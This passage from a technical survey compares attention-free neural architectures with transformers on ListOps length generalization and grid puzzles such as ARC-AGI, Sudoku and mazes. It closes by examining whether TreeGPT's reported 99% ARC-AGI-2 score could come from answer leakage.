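The first line of this attention-free cell is a two-layer network that takes both children as input and produces four vectors. One is the new content $h$. The other three become gates between 0 and 1, which set how much of the left child, the right child and $h$ goes into the parent. GeLU is a smooth threshold function, LN rescales the result, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

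Tree-LSTM must be given the tree, which typically comes from an external source such as a grammatical analysis of the sentence (*Parallel Recursive LSTM*, 2026). For ListOps, the brackets would supply the tree, but then the network would only have to compute the answer. Later networks therefore try to infer the tree while learning to compute the answer.

### Beam tree recursion, step by step

The simplest way to infer a tree is greedy. A scoring network scores every pair of neighbours, the cell merges the highest-scoring pair, and the process repeats on the shortened sequence. An input of $n$ tokens takes $n-1$ merges.

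Greedy merging is difficult to train. Suppose the input is 2 + 3 × 4, and the network has already merged it into three parts, "2 +", "3 ×" and "4". If the scorer gives a probability of 0.55 to merging the first two parts and 0.45 to merging the last two, the greedy method computes (2 + 3) × 4 = 20 instead of 14. Slightly raising the score of the correct merge would still give 20, so small adjustments provide no signal about which way to move the scores. Researchers have used approximate signals instead, with poor results on ListOps.

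Beam tree recursion keeps several candidate trees, called beams. In the example, a network with two beams keeps both merges and finishes both trees, which give 20 and 14. Each tree's score $s_i$ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its merges. The output is a weighted mix of the root vectors $b_i$:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\,b_i .$$

The weights here are 0.55 and 0.45. Shifting weight to the second tree moves the output closer to the right answer, so training now raises the score of the correct merge. On longer inputs, the network expands every beam at each step and keeps the best trees, so it can also recover from an early merge that looked good but was wrong. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023), this change raised accuracy on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens from 37.9% to 86.7%.

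The first version used a great deal of memory because it ran the cell on every pair of neighbours to score them. *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) instead uses a small scorer that reads only the first 64 numbers of each vector, and runs the cell only on the selected pairs. For expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, this cut peak memory from 27 GB to 2.8 GB. The running time hardly changed, since the merges still have to happen one after another.

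*Recursion in Recursion* reduces the number of merges that must run one after another. It splits the input into chunks of 30 tokens, runs beam tree recursion inside all chunks at once, and repeats the process on the resulting vectors until one remains. A thousand tokens become 34 vectors, then 2, then 1, which takes about 59 sequential merges instead of 999.

### ListOps results under the same split

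The table gives results from *Recursion in Recursion* for networks trained on the original ListOps data, limited to expressions of at most 100 tokens and five arguments per operation. S4D is an SSM from the S4 family, and MEGA is a hybrid of an SSM and attention. CRvNN is a recursive network that merges elements to varying degrees instead of choosing one pair to merge at a time. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The last two columns give the time and peak memory for processing 100 expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens.

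| Network | Original test set | 200–300 tokens | 900–1,000 tokens | 15 arguments | Minutes | GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 72.3 | 31.0 | 14.7 | 22.8 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MEGA | 75.5 | 45.2 | 24.7 | 33.8 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Balanced tree | 59.2 | 43.6 | 31.5 | 44.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CRvNN | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 45.1 | 8.0 | 42.8 |
| Efficient beam tree | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 79.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
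| Efficient beam tree, trained in chunks | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 49.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The networks that infer a tree are almost perfect on inputs ten times as long as those in training, while S4D is barely better than guessing. But the efficient beam tree takes over a hundred times as long to run as S4D. The short running time in the last row applies when the network works in chunks. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea generally tested the trained network without chunks, so getting the accuracy in that row takes about as long as running the network in the row above.

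The efficient beam tree still misses about a fifth of the expressions with 15 arguments per operation. In a control experiment in *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion*, a network given the correct tree for every expression scored 79.5% on that test, and the beam tree, which had to infer its trees, scored 79.6%. Wrong trees therefore can't be the main problem. More likely, the cell hasn't learned to handle operations with more arguments than it saw in training.

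The table in *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* has only one comparable figure for transformers, 57.4% on the original test set, taken from an earlier paper. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024) made a more direct comparison in *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets*, training three networks on the same million expressions, each with at most 100 tokens, five arguments and depth 6. The Neural Data Router is a transformer redesigned for such tasks. It reuses one layer's weights at every level, attends to the nearest match first, and has gates that leave a position unchanged until its inputs are ready.

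| Network | Depth 8–10 | 200–300 tokens | 900–1,000 tokens | 15 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 63.2 | 19.0 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Neural Data Router (24 layers) | 95.1 | 33.3 | 18.2 | 55.6 |
| CRvNN | 100 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 46.1 |

The redesigned transformer does well on the first column, which tests deeper expressions that are no longer than those in training. It fails on the longer expressions, which can also have depth 20. Its layers share weights, so the researchers could run it with 48 layers instead of 24, but this lowered its accuracy on longer inputs. It beats CRvNN on expressions with more arguments, so its more flexible attention has some advantage.

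CRvNN is a borderline case of an attention-free network. It has no queries or keys, but each position takes a weighted mix of the vectors to its left, with weights that depend on which positions the network has already merged away. The beam tree networks are a clearer example of attention-free networks that beat transformers.

The same pattern appears in a second task, where the network must classify the logical relationship between two formulas. The networks were trained on formulas with up to six operators and tested on formulas with twelve. In the 2023 experiments, the efficient beam tree scored 93.0%, MEGA 63.9% and S4D 59.5%. In the 2024 experiments, CRvNN scored 92.2%, the Neural Data Router 73.9% and the transformer 52.3%.

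S4D may not represent newer attention-free networks well, because its transition matrix is the same for every token. None of these comparisons includes Mamba or GDN. The closest evidence comes from Lahoti and colleagues' bracketed arithmetic task, on which Mamba-3 and GDN with negative eigenvalues did well, but they were tested only at 1.6 times the training length. Nobody has shown whether they would stay accurate at ten times the training length, as the beam tree does on ListOps.

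### Two tests with the same name

Long Range Arena, a collection of tests for networks that process long inputs, has its own version of ListOps, with expressions of up to about 2,000 tokens and ten arguments. Networks normally train on expressions as long as those in the test, so their scores usually measure how well they learn from long examples. The length tests on the original ListOps data check whether a rule learned from short expressions also works on long ones.

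*Recursion in Recursion* reports results for both kinds of training on the same Long Range Arena test set, which show how much the difference matters. The score for MEGA in the first column comes from the paper that introduced the model, and a dash means no score was available.

| Network | Trained on Long Range Arena | Trained on short original expressions |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 59.3 | 17.4 |
| MEGA | 63.1 | 25.8 |
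| Balanced tree | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| Efficient beam tree, trained in chunks | 59.0 | 61.7 |
| Efficient beam tree | – | 79.5 |

S4D and the chunked beam tree score about the same in the first column but are 44 points apart in the second. S4D's 59.3% on Long Range Arena and the beam tree's 99.5% on the original length test come from different training data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the networks alone. Pretraining also affects Long Range Arena scores, which makes them even harder to compare across papers.

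The chunked beam tree did slightly better after training only on short expressions than after training on the long ones. It seems to learn the rules poorly from long expressions, perhaps because a wrong answer gives little information about which of hundreds of merges went wrong. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea added the short expressions to the Long Range Arena training set, the chunked beam tree's score rose from 59.0% to 64.1%, while S4D's stayed at about 59%.

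### When the tree doesn't follow the brackets

Balanced trees are fast, and for some tasks they are also the right structure. In the five-cup game, for example, the result is the same wherever the tree divides the sequence of swaps, a property called associativity. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) introduces a cell that tends towards associative merging and applies it in a balanced tree. The network was trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens for 21 tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including parity. On sequences of 41 to 500 tokens, it was perfect on 18 of the tasks and at least 96% accurate on the other three. Training on longer sequences raised its accuracy on those three to at least 99.9%.

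ListOps expressions are harder to divide. If a balanced tree splits MAX(1, 2, 3, 4) after the 1, the part containing 2, 3 and 4 has no operator. The cell that processes this part must pass all three digits up the tree, because which ones matter depends on the operator in the other part. The longer the part, the more information the cell may have to fit into a vector of fixed size.

Pert and colleagues also trained several networks on a million ListOps expressions with up to 40 tokens, nine arguments and depth 3. The first column below shows the average across test lengths for expressions with the same limits on arguments and depth. The second is for expressions of 101 to 200 tokens with up to 14 arguments and depth 5.

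| Network | Same limits on nesting | Longer, wider and deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree of small recurrent networks | 89.9 | 38.8 |
| Balanced tree with the gated cell | 84.1 | 41.4 |
| Balanced tree with the associative cell | 74.7 | 41.5 |
| Best transformer | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| LSTM | 65.9 | 38.9 |

Even a tree that ignores the brackets does better than a transformer here. But on harder expressions, where the nesting goes beyond the training examples, the balanced trees largely lose their advantage, and the LSTM, whose only tree is a simple chain, does about as well. Pert and colleagues didn't test networks that infer their trees with beam search.

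### A looped transformer that counts brackets

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest ListOps result, from a network that its designers call a transformer. After training only on expressions of depth 1 and 2, the network got every test expression right at depths 3 to 30, including one with 41,389 tokens. The ListOps version has 4,416 parameters, and nine of ten training runs succeeded.

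The network adds 1 for every opening bracket and subtracts 1 for every closing one to find the depth at each position. It evaluates all the deepest subexpressions at once, replaces each with its result, and repeats until no brackets remain. An expression of depth 30 takes 30 rounds. In effect the network follows the expression's tree, but it doesn't have to infer that tree because the brackets mark it completely.

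A standard looped transformer with softmax attention didn't learn this method under the same training. Only one in five runs learned ListOps at the training depths, and those runs scored about 40% at depth 3 and 10% at depth 10. The successful network uses attention without softmax, which is a form of linear attention, so the network is arguably attention-free. Bracket counting and the strict separation of subexpressions probably contribute more to its success than the way tokens exchange information.

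Ito and colleagues also trained CRvNN on the same shallow expressions. With about 500 times as many parameters, it scored 67% at depth 3 and 17% at depth 10. The same design had been perfect at depths 8 to 10 after training up to depth 6. A tree-structured design makes the right rule easier to find, but the network still needs deep enough examples to learn how results feed into further operations.

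### The case for and against trees

Tree-structured networks have two advantages on tasks like these. Their computation has the same structure as the problem, so they only have to learn how to combine two parts and, if the tree isn't given, which two to combine. The number of steps also grows with the input. A 20-layer transformer applies 20 layers to every expression, however long, whereas a recursive network keeps merging vectors until one is left. The results at 900 to 1,000 tokens are good evidence that this helps, because the networks were trained only on expressions less than a fifth as long.

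The main practical objection to tree networks is the amount of computation they need. Merges that depend on one another can't run in parallel, and trying many trees multiplies the work. Considering every possible tree exactly is worse, since the computation grows with the cube of the input length, so doubling the input multiplies it by eight. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) gives this as the reason why language modelling dropped explicit trees in favour of attention. Training in chunks makes beam trees much more efficient, but S4D is still several times faster on long inputs.

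It is also unclear how many tasks have a useful tree structure. Arithmetic, logic and program code do, and their brackets or grammar usually mark it. Ordinary sentences have grammatical trees, but a network may not need them. According to *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026), Williams and colleagues found in 2018 that networks could do well on a language task while inferring trees that matched no meaningful structure. A good score on such a task is weak evidence that the tree helped.

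Results on natural language are modest. *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CRvNN, reports that it did relatively poorly on one sentiment test but better than most earlier tree-inferring networks on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea put a beam tree underneath a stack of attention layers. This combination scored 76.5% on the main MNLI test, compared with 76.4% for attention layers alone.

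The evidence that trees beat attention comes from small, single-task networks tested on synthetic expressions. None of these experiments tests a tree-structured network as a large language model. Most tree networks also reduce the whole input to one vector. That suits a question with a one-digit answer but not a language model, which has to predict a token at every position.

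## Testing on grid puzzles: ARC, Sudoku and mazes

In a grid puzzle, cells that affect one another may be far apart in any direction, and nothing marks which ones belong together, as brackets do in a nested expression. The top-left digit of a Sudoku can depend on a clue in the bottom row, and one wall in the middle of a maze can change most of the shortest path. A network therefore has to move information across the whole grid. Researchers have compared attention with other ways of doing this by building each into the same small network and training it on the same puzzles.

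### Scoring an ARC-AGI task

ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each task has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few pairs of input and output grids, usually two or three. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the whole output grid. Grids have up to ten colours and range from a single cell to 30 × 30. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the input contains several kinds of objects and the solver, without being told to count, has to identify the kind that appears most often.

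ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder. Its grids are larger on average and use more colours, and its tasks require the solver to apply several rules in sequence. This makes them harder to solve with programs that search through combinations of hand-written operations. Both versions have public evaluation tasks and hidden tasks for official scores. Most of the small-network results below use the public ones.

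The official measure, pass@2, counts a task as solved if either of two attempts gets every cell right. The second attempt allows for tasks whose examples fit more than one rule.

Small networks usually choose their attempts by a vote. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes a procedure in which a program makes about 880 altered copies of each test input by rotating or reflecting the grid and swapping colours. The network answers each copy separately. The program then undoes the alterations in the answers and counts how often each grid occurs. The two most common grids become the two attempts. If the correct grid came third, it would count towards pass@5 but not pass@2.

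### What the best systems score

The small networks are useful for controlled comparisons, but they score far below the best systems. In the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 competition, four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the best reached 91.25%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the winning entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

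One of the top entries, which Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents write programs to transform the grids, then test and revise those programs. They run on a language model that uses a form of attention and has 176 billion parameters, about 25,000 times as many as the small networks below. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices, so this result doesn't show how much attention contributes.

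Some testing of the largest models has moved to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal notes that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December, but only with a special test setup.

### A small block applied hundreds of times

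The small networks are based on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer using two small transformers, one updating more often than the other. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer block and about 7 million parameters.

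TRM keeps one vector per cell for each of three things: the puzzle $x$, the current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$. The block $f$ first improves the notes several times, then uses them to update the answer:

$$z\leftarrow f(x+y+z)\quad (n\text{ times}),\qquad y\leftarrow f(y+z)\quad (\text{once}).$$

Only the first update includes the puzzle as input, which allows a single block to distinguish its two jobs. For Sudoku, $n$ is 6, so one cycle applies the block seven times. Each improvement step has three cycles, and the network takes 16 steps on each test puzzle. The block has two layers, so each puzzle passes through 7 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 672 layers in total.

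During training, the network gives its best answer after every improvement step, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in that answer. A separate output learns to predict whether the answer is right, so that training can move on to another puzzle early.

TRM's repetition makes it a good setting for comparing ways of mixing information. The main theoretical limit on transformers and Mamba in state tracking is their fixed number of layers, and the 672 layers TRM gets through repetition are probably plenty for an 81-cell Sudoku. Each layer of the original block has one part that moves information between cells and another that processes each cell separately, so researchers can replace the first part without changing the rest of the method.

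Jolicoeur-Martineau tried two ways of mixing information between grid positions. One is attention over the whole grid rather than only earlier cells. The other is the dense mixing used in MLP-Mixer, which has a fixed weight for each pair of positions.

### Replacing attention with Mamba-2

Wang and Reid added two blocks that contain Mamba-2. One has two Mamba-2 layers followed by attention, and the other replaces that attention with dense mixing. The table shows pass@2 for ARC-AGI-1 and exact accuracy for difficult 9 × 9 Sudokus and 30 × 30 mazes, all in percent. The last column gives parameter counts in millions. Where the counts differ between tasks, the Sudoku count comes first, followed by the count for ARC and mazes.

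| Block | ARC-AGI-1 | Sudoku | Mazes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 43.88 | 72.2 | 60.8 | 6.83 |
| Mamba-2 and attention | 45.88 | 66.5 | 80.6 | 6.86 |
| Mamba-2 and dense mixing | 32.1 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 6.28 / 13.24 |
| Dense mixing | 29.6 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 5.00 / 19.0 |

Only the models in the last two rows are attention-free. They clearly beat attention on Sudoku but clearly lose to it on ARC-AGI-1 and mazes. The dense-mixing result on ARC-AGI-1 comes from Jolicoeur-Martineau, whose own comparison shows the same gap, with attention scoring 44.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, attention scored 7.8% and dense mixing 2.4%.

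Dense mixing beats attention on Sudoku with fewer parameters and does worse on the larger grids with almost three times as many, so a lack of parameters can't explain either result. The extra parameters may even lower accuracy. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave the Sudoku network four layers instead of two and shortened the loop to compensate, its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, apparently because it overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles.

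The hybrid's two-point lead over attention on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence. The lead is about eight of 400 tasks, and chance variation in the choice of tasks would alone give each score a standard error of about 2.5 points. Wang and Reid also report that, with five attempts, the hybrid solved 31 test inputs that the attention network missed, while the attention network solved 23 that the hybrid missed. If either network were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 54 inputs, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

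The two networks differed more clearly in how their votes were distributed. The hybrid produced an average of 340 different answers per puzzle, and the attention network 267. The hybrid's votes were also more spread out, with 33% going to its most common answer against 41% for attention. This helps when the correct answer is rare, because a single wrong answer is less likely to dominate the vote. With one attempt the two networks scored almost the same (40.50% and 40.75%), but with 1,000 attempts the hybrid scored 69.75% and the attention network 65.50%. ARC-AGI counts only the first two answers, so the additional correct ones are of limited use there.

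### Why Wang and Reid did not test Mamba-2 alone

Mamba-2 reads a sequence in one direction. If it reads a Sudoku row by row from the top left, the first cell receives no information from any other cell. Applying the block again doesn't help, because no cell comes before the first. If that cell is blank, the network can only guess its digit, whatever its weights are. Other cells near the top are affected to a lesser degree, because they never receive the clues below them.

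Wang and Reid therefore added attention or dense mixing to every Mamba-2 block so that information could travel both ways. A second recurrent layer that reads the grid backwards could also do this, as in Hydra, a two-way SSM by Hwang and colleagues. A language model avoids the problem because it reads the whole puzzle before it starts to write the answer. The row is missing from the table because the experiment used a one-way layer to fill in the grid in place, so it doesn't show how well a two-way recurrent network would do.

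Mamba-2 seems to contribute little to the attention-free results. On Sudoku, the block that combines it with dense mixing scored slightly lower than dense mixing alone. On ARC-AGI-1, the combination scored 2.5 points higher with fewer parameters, but the two scores come from different research groups.

### Dense mixing on small and large grids

Sudoku suits dense mixing because the constraints between cells are the same in every puzzle. Each cell must differ from the 20 others in its row, column and box. A network with one weight for each pair of positions can learn this pattern as fixed weights, while an attention layer has to compute which cells are related from their contents and position encodings.

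The walls of a maze determine which cells should exchange information, and they differ from maze to maze. Attention computes its weights from the contents of the cells, so it can adapt to the walls directly. Dense mixing can adapt to them only indirectly, through the processing between mixing steps.

Grid size is another difficulty. A dense mixing matrix has 81² = 6,561 weights for an 81-cell Sudoku but 900² = 810,000 for a 30 × 30 grid, 123 times as many. The three matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in attention have 786,432 weights in this network, whatever the grid size. Dense mixing also has to learn the same fact separately for each location. Learning that a wall between cells 5 and 6 blocks the path doesn't help it with a wall between cells 305 and 306. The mazes come with only 1,000 training examples, each in eight orientations, which may be too few to cover every location.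 Jolicoeur-Martineau also suspects that dense mixing has too much capacity on large grids and lacks helpful built-in assumptions about them.

ARC-AGI grids can be as large as 30 × 30, and most tasks have a rule that applies wherever an object is, such as "fill every enclosed area", so weights tied to particular positions are a disadvantage. Dense mixing still solved nearly 30% of ARC-AGI-1 within two attempts, compared with 21.0% for a larger network without the repeated refinement. Its complete failure on mazes therefore doesn't mean that it can't learn anything about grids of that size.

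### Unstable maze results

The maze scores of the two networks with attention are less reliable than the other scores in the table. Wang and Reid found that accuracy swung between 6% and 85% from one saved version of a network to the next, and they call the results preliminary. The hybrid's 20-point lead could easily have been a deficit if training had stopped earlier or later.

A flaw in the training data may have contributed. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* that TRM's code gives some mazes inconsistent answers. Suppose a maze is an open 2 × 2 square with the start at the top left and the exit at the bottom right. Going right and then down is as short as going down and then right. The program that made the mazes always breaks such ties the same way, for example by choosing "right, then down". TRM's code creates extra training examples by rotating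 and reflecting each maze along with its answer. Reflecting this maze across the diagonal from start to exit leaves it unchanged but turns the answer into "down, then right". The network then sees the same maze with two different answers, and the test accepts only one.

In their own runs, Glass and colleagues got 84.6% without the extra examples, close to the published score of 85.3%, and 11.7% with the inconsistent ones. After they recomputed the answer for every altered maze, TRM with attention reached about 94.5% at its best.

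Inconsistent answers can't explain all of the instability. Even with the corrected mazes, one of two TRM runs fell from a peak of 94.0% to 72.1% by the end of training. Glass and colleagues used attention in all their maze networks, so it is unknown whether correct answers would also help dense mixing. Dense mixing scored exactly zero in two separate studies where networks with attention often did well, which suggests a deeper problem than training noise.

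### How much of the Sudoku result is due to mixing

Replacing attention with dense mixing raised TRM's Sudoku accuracy by almost 13 points. Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed other parts of the method one at a time, and several of these changes had similar or larger effects.

| Version of TRM | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, with dense mixing | 87.4 |
| No running average of the weights | 79.9 |
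| Attention in place of dense mixing | 74.7 |
| One hidden state in place of two | 71.9 |
| Errors adjust only the last two updates | 56.5 |

The last change affects only training. In the standard version, the error signal passes back through a full cycle of seven applications of the block. Limiting it to the last two lowers the score by 31 points, more than twice the drop from switching to attention.

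The result also depends on when training stops. Glass and colleagues trained TRM with dense mixing twice. The runs peaked at 88.4% and 88.1% accuracy but ended at 70.0% and 84.6%, while accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising, which is a typical sign of overfitting. The drop in the first run is larger than the difference between attention and dense mixing. Dense mixing probably does have an advantage, though, because Wang and Reid also found that attention did much worse, at 72.2%.

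Glass and colleagues then replaced the two hidden states with one, in which each number is a running average of the block's past outputs. Some averages change quickly and others slowly, and the network reads its answer only from the slow ones. With dense mixing, this version scored 91.2% on 422,786 test puzzles after training on 1,000. Increasing the improvement steps per test puzzle from 16 to 64 raised the score to 96.7% without further training. Removing the averaging reduced the score to 55.0%, even though the network still solved over 99% of its training puzzles.

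An attention-free network can solve almost all of these very hard Sudokus. Glass and colleagues didn't test an attention version of the same design on Sudoku, so the higher scores don't show that the attention-free version's advantage has grown.

### Where the ARC scores come from

If most of the score on ARC-AGI comes from the training method, the comparison between blocks is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) examined this for HRM. It first confirmed that HRM works on hidden tasks, which its designers had never seen. HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 41% on the public ones. Part of this drop may be because the hidden tasks are somewhat harder, and a network that had merely overfitted the public tasks might have dropped to 10% or less. HRM scored only 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

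The analysis then tested the method's components separately. Replacing HRM's two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by at most about five points. The outer loop, which feeds the network's result back in for another round, mattered much more. Allowing one round of refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

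In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from repeating layers. They compared a transformer that runs four layers eight times with one that runs 32 different layers once. Both do the same amount of computation, but the looped one has an eighth of the parameters. With a single attempt per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, the looped transformer scored 40.0% and the other 23.75%.

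However, a network may not need such a loop to reach TRM's level. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after 90 minutes of training on one graphics card. It writes the output grid one token at a time, so later cells can build on earlier ones. This may give it some of the extra steps that the other networks get from a loop.

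Altered copies of the tasks also help, again mainly during training. ARC Prize found that 300 copies per task worked almost as well as the 1,000 that HRM's designers used, and that 30 came within four points of the best score. Reducing the number of votes at test time made less difference.

Training on the evaluation tasks themselves contributed most to HRM's score. HRM trains on the example pairs of those tasks but never on the answers to their test inputs. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. When it answers, the network receives the input grid and a label that identifies the task, but not the task's examples, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which label. It therefore can't attempt a new task until it has trained on that task's examples. TRM uses task labels in the same way.

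The block-swap experiment can show only a limited amount about attention, because TRM's training algorithm extracts the rule from the examples and the block only has to apply it to one grid. A language model that solves an ARC task from its prompt has to look back at the examples and compare them, which should favour attention because of its strong recall. A network that replaces attention successfully in TRM could therefore still fail when it has to infer the rule from a prompt.

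Gao and colleagues also added a short convolution to their looped transformer, which raised its score from 45.3% to 53.8%. The convolution helped most in the part that processes each cell separately and didn't help at the inputs to attention. Removing the softmax from attention, which makes it a form of linear attention, reduced the score to 2.0%. They conclude that ARC-AGI requires strongly nonlinear processing, but they changed nothing else to suit the new layer, so training may have failed. Ito and colleagues' looped network also had no softmax, yet it evaluated nested expressions almost perfectly.

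### Attention-free networks designed for grids

Dense mixing treats a grid as a list of positions, so the network has to learn which positions are neighbours. Other attention-free networks have this information built into their architecture.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a separate network from scratch for each task, using only that task. It looks for the shortest description of the task's grids, on the principle that a simple rule describes them more briefly than a list of cells. Instead of attention, the network has layers designed for grids, including one that shifts information by one cell. ARC Prize reports a score of 21% pass@2 on ARC-AGI-1.

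CompressARC scores well below HRM's 41%, but HRM learns from hundreds of tasks at once. ARC Prize suspects that HRM would score about the same as CompressARC if it had to train on each task separately. If so, HRM's lead comes from its additional training data rather than attention. ARC Prize didn't run that experiment. The closest result is the 31% HRM scored after training on all the evaluation tasks together.

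Researchers have also applied two other attention-free designs to ARC, convolutional networks and neural cellular automata. A convolution computes each cell's new value from the cells around it, using the same weights everywhere. A neural cellular automaton applies one such local rule repeatedly, so information spreads a little further with each step. Both avoid the main weakness of dense mixing, because what they learn about a wall or an object in one place applies everywhere else.

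Convolutions are weak over long distances, since information has to pass through all the cells in between. In principle, TRM's loop runs enough layers to overcome this even on the mazes. A signal that moves one cell per layer needs 110 layers to follow a path of 110 cells, and about as many again to trace the path back. TRM runs 480 layers with the settings that Glass and colleagues used for mazes. Neither Jolicoeur-Martineau nor Wang and Reid tested a purely convolutional block, so the failures of dense mixing on large grids may be weak evidence about attention-free networks in general.

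## Checking a headline result: TreeGPT's 99% on ARC-AGI-2

In September 2025, a very small attention-free network called TreeGPT appeared to have solved ARC-AGI-2. Li (2025), in *Asterisk Operator*, reports that it reached 99% validation accuracy with 3.16 million parameters after an hour and a half of training. TreeGPT's comparison table gives 1% for a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, about 400 times as many. If the 99% is comparable to a usual ARC-AGI-2 score, TreeGPT was far better than any transformer available at the time.

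The highest AI score listed in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) in May 2025 was 3.0%. Human participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. TRM, which has about twice as many parameters as TreeGPT, scored 7.8%. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports about 15% after training a TRM for longer.

TreeGPT's score is surprising but could still be right, so it is worth checking whether its design could produce it. The comparison with Mamba-2 doesn't help much, because Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, and 1% of a 120-task evaluation set is about one task.

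### How far information travels

TreeGPT reads a puzzle as a line of tokens, each with its own vector. A small feedforward network updates every vector using only the token's own vector and its neighbour's. Li later wrote the general form of this update as

$$h_i^{(t+1)}=\phi\!\left(h_i^{(t)},\{h_j^{(t)}: j\text{ is a neighbour of }i\}\right).$$

TreeGPT's encoder passes messages from left to right, so each token's neighbour is the token before it. The decoder, which comes second, passes them from right to left.

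All tokens update at the same time, and each update uses the neighbour's old vector, so information moves one token per step. If the tokens updated one after another, each using its neighbour's new vector, a single pass could carry information along the whole line, as in a recurrent network. TreeGPT has two layers with two iterations each, so information can move at most four tokens in each direction. The output at any position can therefore depend on at most nine tokens, the one at that position and the four on either side.

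The table shows how many tokens away the relevant information is in an example puzzle with three worked examples, followed by the test input and the answer. All grids in this puzzle are the same size and written row by row. The distances don't count any markers between rows and grids.

| Distance from a cell in the answer to | 10 × 10 grids | 20 × 20 grids | 30 × 30 grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell below it | 10 | 20 | 30 |
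| The same cell in the test input | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| The same cell in the last example's output | 200 | 800 | 1,800 |
| The same cell in the first example's input | 700 | 2,800 | 6,300 |

TreeGPT can connect a cell to the one below it only if the grid is at most four cells wide. To reach the matching cell in the test input of a 10 × 10 puzzle, it would need 50 layers of two iterations each. With two layers, it can't compare the worked examples, so it can't infer the rule.

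TRM also answers without being given the worked examples, because it learns each task's rule during training and looks it up by a label. Even if TreeGPT's weights contained the rule, it would still need the grid to which the rule applies, and it can't access that grid when predicting most cells of the answer.

A real tree would shorten the distances. A balanced tree over the 10 × 10 puzzle's 800 tokens would have ten levels, so a message could go up to the root and down to any other token within 20 steps. But TreeGPT connects only adjacent tokens. Calling one of them the root creates no shortcut, because messages to and from it still have to pass through every token in between. Rerunning the whole network in an outer loop would extend the reach by only four tokens per round, so covering the test input would take 25 rounds.

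Li's own theory leads to the same conclusion. Li proves that local updates can do anything a message-passing network can do, provided the number of steps equals the graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes. A line of 800 tokens has a diameter of 799.

TreeGPT's code is public, so anyone can test this by changing the colour of one cell in a worked example and running the network again. If the outputs for the answer grid stay exactly the same, the network isn't using that cell. An unexpected change would mean the network has a longer path that the equations leave out.

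### How the network could see the answer

A network with such a short reach could still score 99% if the correct answer were within its window. This can happen when a network is trained to predict the next token, because it receives the whole text, including the answer, and predicts the next token at every position. Language models prevent copying the answer by letting each position receive information only from earlier ones.

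TreeGPT's decoder sends information in the opposite direction. Suppose part of the answer grid is 3, 0, 7, 5:

| Token at this position | 3 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token to predict | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Token to the right | 0 | 7 | 5 |

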